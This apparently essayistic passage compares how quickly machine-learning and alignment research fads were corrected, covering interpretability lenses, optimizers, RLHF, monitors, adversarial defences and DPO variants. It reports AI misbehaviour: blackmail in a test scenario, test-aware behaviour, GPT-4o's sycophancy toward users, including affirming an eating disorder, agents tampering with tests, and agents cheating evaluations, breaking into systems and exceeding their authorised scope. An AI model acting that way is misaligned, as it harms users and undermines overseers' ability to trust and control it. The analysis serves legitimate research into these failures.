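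These improvements resemble the race to build better sparse autoencoders, since researchers judge each new lens mainly by how reliably it finds an intermediate concept. This measure is better than reconstruction error because the right answer is known. For example, given "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun", the lens should show "Mars". But an auditor needs to know whether the lens shows what a model is hiding, and lenses can get steadily better at finding intermediate concepts without getting better at that.

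The people behind this work were also closely connected. The R-lens files, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, use the same 25-text recipe and are in the account of Camila Blank, who had worked on Nanda's replication. Lindsey leads the team that built the original lens, and Ayonrinde did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. People with no visible tie to these groups also contributed, but some of the most thorough experiments came from people who knew the inventors or their reviewers.

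### What only the company can check

The experiments on open-weight models test whether the tools work in general. Outsiders cannot use them to check what Anthropic concluded about Claude, because they have no access to Claude's internal activity. One conclusion that matters a great deal for safety concerns a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues removed 28 directions related to recognising a test, the model mentioned being tested in 3% of cases instead of 71%, and resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 attempts instead of none.

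Nanda found this result less convincing than the others but still expected some real effect. Removing those directions may stop the model from writing words such as "test", and not writing them may itself change the model's behavior. An outsider with access could try to separate the two explanations, for instance by blocking the words in the output while leaving the internal activity alone. Outsiders without access have to wait for Anthropic to investigate.

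Open-weight models are only partial substitutes for closed ones. Bazzani and Mossing found that Claude Opus 4.8 could identify a book's period or a writer's native language from the text alone much more accurately than Qwen3-8B could. An NLA therefore has less hidden knowledge to bring out in Qwen3-8B, and the same test there would reveal less about the NLA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an interpretability survey, lists remaining limits of the J-lens, such as its focus on single words and its uninformative results in late layers, but outsiders cannot measure how much these limits affect a closed model.

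Companies sometimes let outsiders examine their models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR did not verify what the companies reported about themselves, and the companies could ask for passages to be removed. They could also drop out without public notice, so a company could have hidden something embarrassing by leaving.

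Lack of access hinders outsiders more on some questions than on others. OpenAI tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave by having it respond to real conversations from an earlier model's users. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.75 with the company's private data and by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Outsiders who can query the model can therefore use public data to make such predictions nearly as well as insiders. But no public dataset can replace access to a model's internal activity.

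Companies also decide which questions about their models get attention. The think tank IAPS examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or none on model organisms, on safety among many interacting AI systems or on designs that are safe from the start, and it did not expect the companies' incentives to change much. That forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms, since Anthropic ran its auditing game in 2025 and outsiders repeated it on an open-weight model. Outsiders can build model organisms without a company's help, so research on them depends less on company priorities than checking claims about Claude does.

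A company could let approved researchers check some results without giving them the model's parameters. The J-lens produces a short list of words for each layer and position, and the company could let these researchers request the lists for their own prompts. They could then repeat the blackmail experiment's readings. To repeat the intervention, they would also need the company to run modified versions of the model on request.

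## What does commercial adoption reveal about a method?

Outsiders can rarely repeat a company's internal experiments, but they can sometimes find out which methods it uses. These choices are evidence of how well the methods work, because a company that trains with a bad method has to pay for the failure. If a training run costs $100 million, a method that gets the same result from half the data saves up to $50 million, and one that ruins the run halfway through wastes about as much. A university group that picks the wrong method for a small experiment loses far less and may never discover the mistake.

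However, a company learns only from failures it can see. It will notice if a training run collapses, but because nobody trains a $100 million model twice to compare, it probably won't notice that a run took 10% longer than necessary.

### The race to replace AdamW

A faster optimizer saves money directly. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, made up over 95% of the cost of the model DeepSeek V3, according to Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The standard optimizer has long been AdamW, which adjusts each parameter w separately:

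w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here m is a running average of the gradient (how the error changes as w changes), v is a running average of its square, and ε prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the step size, and the weight decay λ pulls w towards zero.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters W together. It writes the averaged gradient as PΣQᵀ, which separates the directions of change (P and Q) from their strengths (Σ), and then discards the strengths:

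W ← W − η × PQᵀ

Muon therefore updates weak directions as much as strong ones. The extra calculation makes each training step slower, but Muon may need fewer steps.

Researchers claimed that Muon and seven other new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW, and another three times as fast. Yet hardly any company had switched to one of them by 2025. Either companies were ignoring a way to halve their largest training cost, or the claims were wrong.

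Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of four sizes. They used between one and eight times the standard amount of data, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time and kept whatever helped, until nothing helped any more. This was too expensive for the largest models, so they predicted the best settings for those from the smaller ones. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's error at different amounts of data D,

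L(D) = α × D^(−B) + β

and calculated how much data AdamW would need to match each rival. The ratio of the two amounts is the speed-up.

| Model size (parameters) | Speed-up over tuned AdamW | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier claim | 2× | 50% |
| 130 million | Up to 1.4× | 29% |
| 300 and 520 million | About 1.3× | 23% |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1× | 9% |

At 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten ordinary benchmarks and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%. Wen and colleagues predicted from fitted curves that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

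As in metric learning, researchers had copied a weak baseline. Several papers took AdamW's settings from the 2020 paper on GPT-3. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers. Soap's inventors had tuned the baseline separately, and the 1.4× speedup they claimed was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

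Some researchers still tune new methods more carefully than the baselines they compare them with. In November 2026, *Tune the Baseline First* reported that about 90% of the gain from one change to Muon's weight decay disappeared in small models once the ordinary version was tuned just as carefully. The remaining gain grew with model size.

### Why did some companies use Muon anyway?

The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon, and DeepSeek later used Muon for V4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in error that can spoil a run. Both models are far larger than any in the controlled comparison, which had suggested that Muon's advantage would disappear at that scale.

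The prediction may have been too pessimistic. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains last if researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow. Some of the original team reached a similar conclusion in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), after replacing weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix and each update fixed. With this rule, Muon kept a speed-up of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it reached a lower error than AdamW, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

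Muon also suits large companies' hardware. A company needs to process a large batch of text at each step to keep thousands of chips busy. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW quickly becomes unstable as batches grow, while Muon still works well. Another 2025 comparison, by Semenov and colleagues, found that two other alternatives beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because Semenov's group used much smaller batches. Both results could be right for people with different equipment.

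The answer also depends on whether someone wants to save data or time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when the researchers measured running time. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in that small experiment, whereas Wen and colleagues cite work that cut the overhead of such methods to under 10%. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar trade-off in generative models with up to 15 billion parameters.

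Even a real saving in pretraining might be lost before the model reaches customers. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of data to parameters. If this holds for the largest models, companies that switched to Muon may have chosen the worse optimizer for the product they sell, and they would have no AdamW model to compare it with.

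Some companies may copy each other. Moonshot's researchers had published a claim that Muon was twice as fast, so the company was partly relying on its own claim. DeepSeek may have tested Muon carefully, or it may have assumed that what worked for Moonshot would work for it, and outsiders can't tell which from the choice alone. Secrecy also makes the record harder to interpret, because observers can count the companies that publish their training methods but miss any that tried Muon and dropped it without saying so.

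Moonshot's Kimi K2 shows that a version of Muon can stably train a very large model, which no university could have afforded to test. It is much weaker evidence that Muon beats a well-tuned AdamW, since Moonshot published only one such run and had modified the optimizer.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread much further than Muon. It starts with comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict these choices:

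P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people actually made.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually maximises the average of

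r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability before this stage. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model may find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Companies had good reasons to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. RLHF also works when nobody can write down what makes an answer good, as long as people can recognise a good answer. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success gave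 other companies a reason to adopt it too.

This success showed that people found the models useful and liked talking to them. Following a user's instructions is also part of alignment, so pleasing users and aligning a model are overlapping goals. But a model can please users without being aligned if they prefer an answer that is bad for them, can't tell that an answer is wrong, or are happy with an answer that harms somebody else. A company would see high ratings and steady sales in all three cases.

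### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

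An invented example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w and user feedback has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total whenever

0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) > 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w)

This is true when w is below 0.625. With the same two signals, training would favour honesty at a weight of 0.7 and flattery at 0.6.

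Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. In hands-on testing, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

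A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the update had trained the model partly on the same thing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in their evaluators to look better without being better. Here, the same quirks affected both the training signal and the test.

The problem was hard to miss once everyone had the update. The model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry. Its replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

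OpenAI began releasing its GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

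Five days is far faster than the other corrections described so far, but OpenAI was correcting a product and still had the previous version ready to use. It kept training on user feedback, but planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Researchers still have to find another way to determine whether approval is a sound training target.

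### Which failures can users notice?

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. No laboratory test comes close to that scale, so customers are very good at finding rare failures that are easy to recognise, such as an answer in the wrong language.

Customers are much worse at finding failures that look like success than at finding obvious ones. If a programming agent tampers with its tests so that broken code passes, the customer sees what looks like a finished job. A single flattering reply looks like a compliment, and the pattern became obvious only after many people compared their conversations. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its users have nothing to compare its behaviour with, because they don't see the tests. Customers also can't yet encounter problems that would arise only in much more capable systems.

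Companies also see far more of this evidence than outsiders do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers hold the usage logs and incident reports, and have financial reasons to play down what they find there. Theit study covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. Since the universities' share was also low, commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation, though academics may avoid these subjects partly because they lack the data.

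### Safety tools that laboratories use themselves

Few customers pay for tools that detect a model's hidden intentions. The closest thing to a market test is whether a laboratory uses such a tool in its own work, since the laboratory then has to pay for the computing power and for staff to investigate the tool's alarms.

In explaining why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned to more immediate safety work, Lindsey reported that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Demand for such monitors is growing because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

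Internal use tests a monitor's false alarm rate much better than it tests how many real cases the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million conversations a day, and the model does something seriously wrong in 10 of them. The monitor catches 8 but also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000 a day. Staff would have to go through roughly 1,250 alarms to find each real case. They would notice this on the first day and fix the monitor or switch it off, but they would learn about the two missed cases only if someone noticed the damage. A monitor that caught only one of the ten but rarely raised a false alarm would be much more pleasant to work with and might stay in use for years.

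A laboratory can measure the missing part by planting known cases, but the planted cases may not resemble real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious for similar reasons. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

Some commercial demand exists. In September 2026 Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which describes probes that read a model's internal activity to detect when it is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The same month, Ai2, the institute behind the open OLMo models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Ai2 publishes its whole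 training process, so outsiders can check that work in a way they cannot check Anthropic's monitors. Customers are also interested. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two analysts at Barclays who have developed a way to monitor AI with interpretability. A bank has its own reasons to want to know when a model goes wrong, but a podcast discussion of a method does not show that there is a large market for it.

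### Demand for alignment after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests, and AISI reported another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards. It changed its alignment and security work within about a month of the incidents.

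The incidents also created demand for people who could explain them. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer as staff tried to understand what had gone wrong. A price of more than $5 billion suggests that OpenAI expected interpretability to be valuable, but it is weak evidence of whether Goodfire's methods work.

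A stronger sign came in September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authorised scope and on a test of reporting what it had done. OpenAI had released a model in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time poor alignment results were enough to stop a launch. However, OpenAI could measure these failures, and business customers would have minded them a great deal, since an agent that uses apps without permission is a bad product as well as a misaligned one.

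Government pressure may have helped outside testers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. OpenAI had explored buying one of the four assessors, whose backers include Anthropic. The programme has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

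Competition can lead companies to give safety less weight. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve their successors.

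## Have alignment booms really corrected more slowly?

Alignment does not look slower if we compare only how long corrections took. Researchers in metric learning, a mainstream field with shared datasets, took about four years to find that their new loss functions were barely better than the old ones. Interpretability researchers took less than a year and a half to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simple baselines. But the two fields differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused either delay. Two other booms make the cause easier to identify, because both had many competing groups and open code but mainly lacked a trustworthy way to score results.

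### Defences against adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In research on image classifiers, the usual rule lets an attacker change each pixel by a small amount, often 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little to change what a person sees. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it gets right whatever permitted change the attacker picks:

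robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min c(xᵢ + δ)

Here c is 1 if the classifier labels the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise, and the minimum runs over every permitted change δ. Nobody can try them all, so researchers search for damaging changes and report the accuracy that remains. Because a search can miss some, the reported figure is an upper limit on the true accuracy, and a poor search makes a defence look better than it is. Everyone agreed on what the images showed, but researchers had no search they could rely on.

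*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (November 2015), introduced a defence that cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to below 0.5%. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as each pixel changes, and the defence shrank the relevant gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and colleagues gave this as the reason the defence worked. It was also a reason for suspicion, since an attack without a useful gradient to follow can fail even when there are as many damaging changes as before. By January 2018, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reported that newer attacks by Carlini and Wagner could defeat the defence.

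The following month, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted for that year's meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked by distorting the gradient that attackers use. Six of those failed completely against attacks designed to get around this, and the seventh failed partly. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it, held up best. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and the attacks did not disprove its inventors' claims.

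Outsiders refuted these defences before the conference met, but researchers kept proposing defences with similar flaws. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the share of new defences that their inventors had tested against purpose-built attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences to illustrate different ideas, rather than for their weakness, they broke all 13 using well-known attack techniques. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting the attack to their own.

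Secrecy and stubbornness explain little of this. The code for all 13 defences was public or available on request, and the inventors of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked. Defenders and attackers, including Papernot, Athalye and Carlini, had even collaborated on guidance for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

Researchers could also misuse good advice. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. One sign is that random guessing finds damaging changes that a gradient search misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers came to wrongly treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound.

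The field got a standard test in 2020, when Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning. They ran the attacks on more than 50 published models, and all but one turned out less robust than reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. That October, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a leaderboard on this test. The field had by then produced over 3,000 papers. The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence that tend to make attacks harder to find without removing the weakness, including any that use randomness. Croce and colleagues chose to score fewer defences so that the scores would be reliable, which means a good defence of an excluded kind would get no score. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on any listed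 defence.

Since then progress has been slow but measurable. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 67% in early 2021, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts it at 75.28%. The test had been fixed, but Bunzel found that papers on robust models still seldom report how accurate an ordinary model would be on unaltered pictures. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the robust models averaged 12 points lower than the best ordinary model and almost 8 points lower than an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

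### Variants of direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from the same kind of human choices as RLHF but leaves out the reward model. It gives each answer y a score

s(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) and π₀(y) are again the answer's probability now and before this stage of training, and β is a constant. For each pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, training then minimises

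loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))))

which pushes the score of A above that of B. Variants soon followed. SimPO drops π₀ and divides by the length of the answer, for example, while ORPO merges this stage with the earlier training on example answers.

Their inventors often compared them on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, in which another language model reads two answers and picks the better one. Such judges are cheap and agree fairly well with people. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores for eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with scores on two large benchmarks that have known answers.

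The 2023 paper that introduced one of the first such benchmarks already reported that judges were swayed by the order of the answers, preferred long ones and favoured models from their own family, as *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts. Feuer and colleagues measured how much such preferences could matter by altering a strong model's answers and having a judge score them again. Getting one important fact wrong in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while shortening the answers lowered it by 63% and a sarcastic tone by 96%.

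They also looked at how DPO itself changed a model's scores. In one case, it raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8. On tests with known answers, safety rose from 43.9 to 48.9, instruction following improved by less than the margin of error, and world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The judge's score alone would have made the model seem to improve far more than it did. A month later, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) described a "model" that won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving every question the same irrelevant reply, written to exploit the judge.

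Researchers have tried to reduce bias in LLM judges, for instance by correcting for length, but problems remain. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts the biases into 12 types and warns that a model trained to score well with a biased judge may learn to exploit it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that bias toward certain styles still distorted rankings, which could penalise models trained on text with less formatting.

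Poor tuning was a separate problem. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained eight methods in the same stages and searched the same range of settings for each. Many of the claimed advantages disappeared. Adding an equivalent of β to ASFT, a method that lacked one, raised its win rate on a summarising task by 43 points.

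One real difference survived, between pairwise and pointwise methods. Pairwise methods, such as DPO, SimPO and ORPO, use only the gap between the good answer and the bad one, while pointwise methods push the good answer up and the bad one down separately. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the four pairwise methods won 19.0–21.5% of their comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto, and the four pointwise methods won 13.5–17.3%. The differences among the pairwise methods were about as large as the margins of error. Gorbatovski and colleagues still relied mostly on language models as judges, though they found a similar pattern on mathematics problems, where pairwise methods did at least as well as pointwise ones.

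*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) avoided judges by scoring models on school mathematics. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO scored highest of the five methods Li tried, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO.

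This evidence that the variants are equal is weaker than it may seem. Li made 19 comparisons and used a strict threshold to allow for that, so a variant whose results varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points fell short. Li also ran each variant with its published settings instead of tuning it, and used only Qwen models, whose results had already misled researchers in the reasoning-reward episode. A software bug made some supposedly separate runs identical, although the ranking held when Li repeated part of the experiment.

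The bigger difficulty is that people use DPO mainly to get answers they like better. Li got an objective test by measuring mathematics performance instead, which is weak evidence of whether people will prefer the answers.

The whole study cost about $705 in computing time, so expense can hardly explain why nobody ran even a small version in early 2024. Opinion had begun to shift before Li's results. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared variants on tests with known answers and found mixed strengths and no overall winner. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) said that the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data. Practice also changed on a small scale. In October 2026, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested four alternatives on two product-review writing tasks,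 found no consistent improvement, and used ordinary DPO for everything else.

### The dated cases

Comparing waits requires the same rules for every case. Each case has two waits, and both start in the month when the first claim that attracted many followers became public. The first wait ends when somebody publishes a test that covers the method as people were then using it, with either a properly prepared rival or a control that could have exposed a useless method. The second ends at the first public sign that people who had been using the method, or building on it, were doing something else. Preprints count from the day they appear, because conference dates can misstate the wait. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares the dates of two conferences and places the refutation of the ICLR defences three months after the defences, but the preprint with the refutation came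 out before either conference.

| Boom | Field | First influential claim | First strong test | First visible change of course | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial defences | Mainstream | November 2015 | February 2018 | By February 2020 | 27 months |
| Metric learning | Mainstream | About 2016 | March 2020 | No clear date | About 4 years |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alignment | December 2022 | December 2023 | December 2023 | 12 months |
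| Sparse autoencoders | Alignment | Autumn 2023 | January 2025 | March 2025 | About 15 months |
| DPO variants | Both | March 2024 | February 2025 | By October 2026 | 11 months |
| Muon and rival optimizers | Mainstream | 2024 | 2025 | None yet | About a year |
| New rewards tried on Qwen | Mainstream | April 2025 | May 2025 | No clear date | 1 month |
| Natural language autoencoders | Alignment | May 2026 | November 2026 | None yet | 6 months |

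The median wait for a strong test is about 20 months for the four mainstream booms and 12 months for the three alignment booms. These figures count variants of DPO as alignment research because people call DPO an alignment method, but thousands of engineers use DPO and its variants just to make chatbots better. If the variants count as mainstream, both medians are about a year.

None of these differences is strong evidence. Even if all three undisputed alignment booms had corrected more slowly than all four mainstream ones, that would happen by chance one time in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three cases from seven. The actual waits overlap almost completely.

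The waits vary much more with the date than with the field. Both booms from before 2020 went more than two years without a strong test, while all six since late 2022 had one within about 15 months. The two older booms are mainstream, which is why the mainstream median is so high. Among the recent booms, the two mainstream waits are one month and about 12 months, and the alignment waits are 6, 12 and about 15 months. This comparison favours the view that alignment corrects more slowly, but it rests on two mainstream cases, one of which is the fastest correction in the table.

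Part of the trend toward shorter waits comes from which booms the table includes. It lists only booms that somebody has tested, so recent ones appear only if they were tested quickly. A boom that began in May 2026, for example, must have been tested within seven months. The table omits booms from the same years that have not been tested yet.

Several of these dates could reasonably be different. Counting from the publication of DPO itself would add most of a year to its correction time. Critics of contrast-consistent search pointed out in 2023, months before the decisive experiments, that a standard statistical technique did almost as well. Two groups reported disappointing results for SAEs in 2024. Attacks had broken defensive distillation before the broader test of February 2018.

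The largest uncertainty is superposition, the hypothesis behind SAEs. It took hold in 2020 and met its first serious challenge in October 2026. If the challengers are right, the longest delay will have been in alignment, at more than six years. The table leaves this case out because the dispute is only two months old.

The dates when researchers changed course are less reliable than the dates of tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in a post that it was giving SAEs lower priority, so that change can be dated to the month. Nobody makes such an announcement for metric learning, where researchers may have changed direction one by one without writing about it. Alignment researchers may therefore look quicker to accept bad news than they are, because they discuss such changes more publicly.

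### What the matched cases suggest about causes

Research on adversarial images comes closest to being a field in which only the test was weak. Researchers found individual errors within months, but one defence's failure gave them no reliable way to judge the next. They had to devise a new attack for each defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could fully automate this. Similar errors kept appearing from 2015 until at least 2020.

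Metric learning and the optimizers both had sound measures of success but badly prepared baselines. The correction took about four years in metric learning and about one for the optimizers, possibly because a better optimizer can save a company millions of dollars, whereas few people lose much if a new way of matching bird photographs is no better than an old one. With only two cases, this explanation is little more than a guess. But metric learning shows that weak baselines can delay a correction for years even when everyone has the right answers.

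The remaining booms each had several weaknesses. Researchers judged SAEs by a poor score, rarely compared them with simple methods and worked in a fairly small field. Studies of DPO variants used biased judges and uneven tuning. Strong tests still came much sooner than they did for metric learning, the opposite of what we would expect if each weakness added its own delay.

One explanation is that people who wanted to use the methods did much of the testing. Google DeepMind's researchers had hoped to use contrast-consistent search and SAEs, and one of the inventors of natural language autoencoders helped test them. People who try to use a method find out if it is useless. In metric learning, by contrast, most papers came from people proposing a new loss function.

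The corrections also differ in how much they settled. Musgrave and colleagues tested new losses on the task they were designed for. The SAE studies used tasks with known answers, such as recognising harmful requests, and could not show how well SAEs would reveal a goal that a model was hiding. The comparisons of DPO variants either kept the biased judges or switched to mathematics. In each alignment case, the first strong test corrected only the part of the claim that people could check, and the rest may still be wrong. The waits for alignment, which are measured up to that test, are therefore probably too short, though nobody can say by how much.

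The most direct comparison may be within one research community. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when specialists in adversarial attacks moved from image classifiers to language models. They kept their skills and their habit of breaking one another's defences, but they no longer had an agreed definition of failure, because "harmful" has no precise meaning, or a limit on what an attacker may do. Many experiments use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, so a defence that filters answers in much the same way can score almost perfectly without being much use. Companies also change their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments on them.

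Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may bring little progress. If so, weak tests can slow correction even when the researchers stay the same, which would be better evidence about causes than any comparison between separate fields. But they offer arguments and examples and don't measure how long corrections take. They also discuss the opposing view that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack and that the field looks less successful because it has moved from a toy problem to real ones, though the toy problem is clearly defined and still unsolved after ten years.

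### Limits of the comparison

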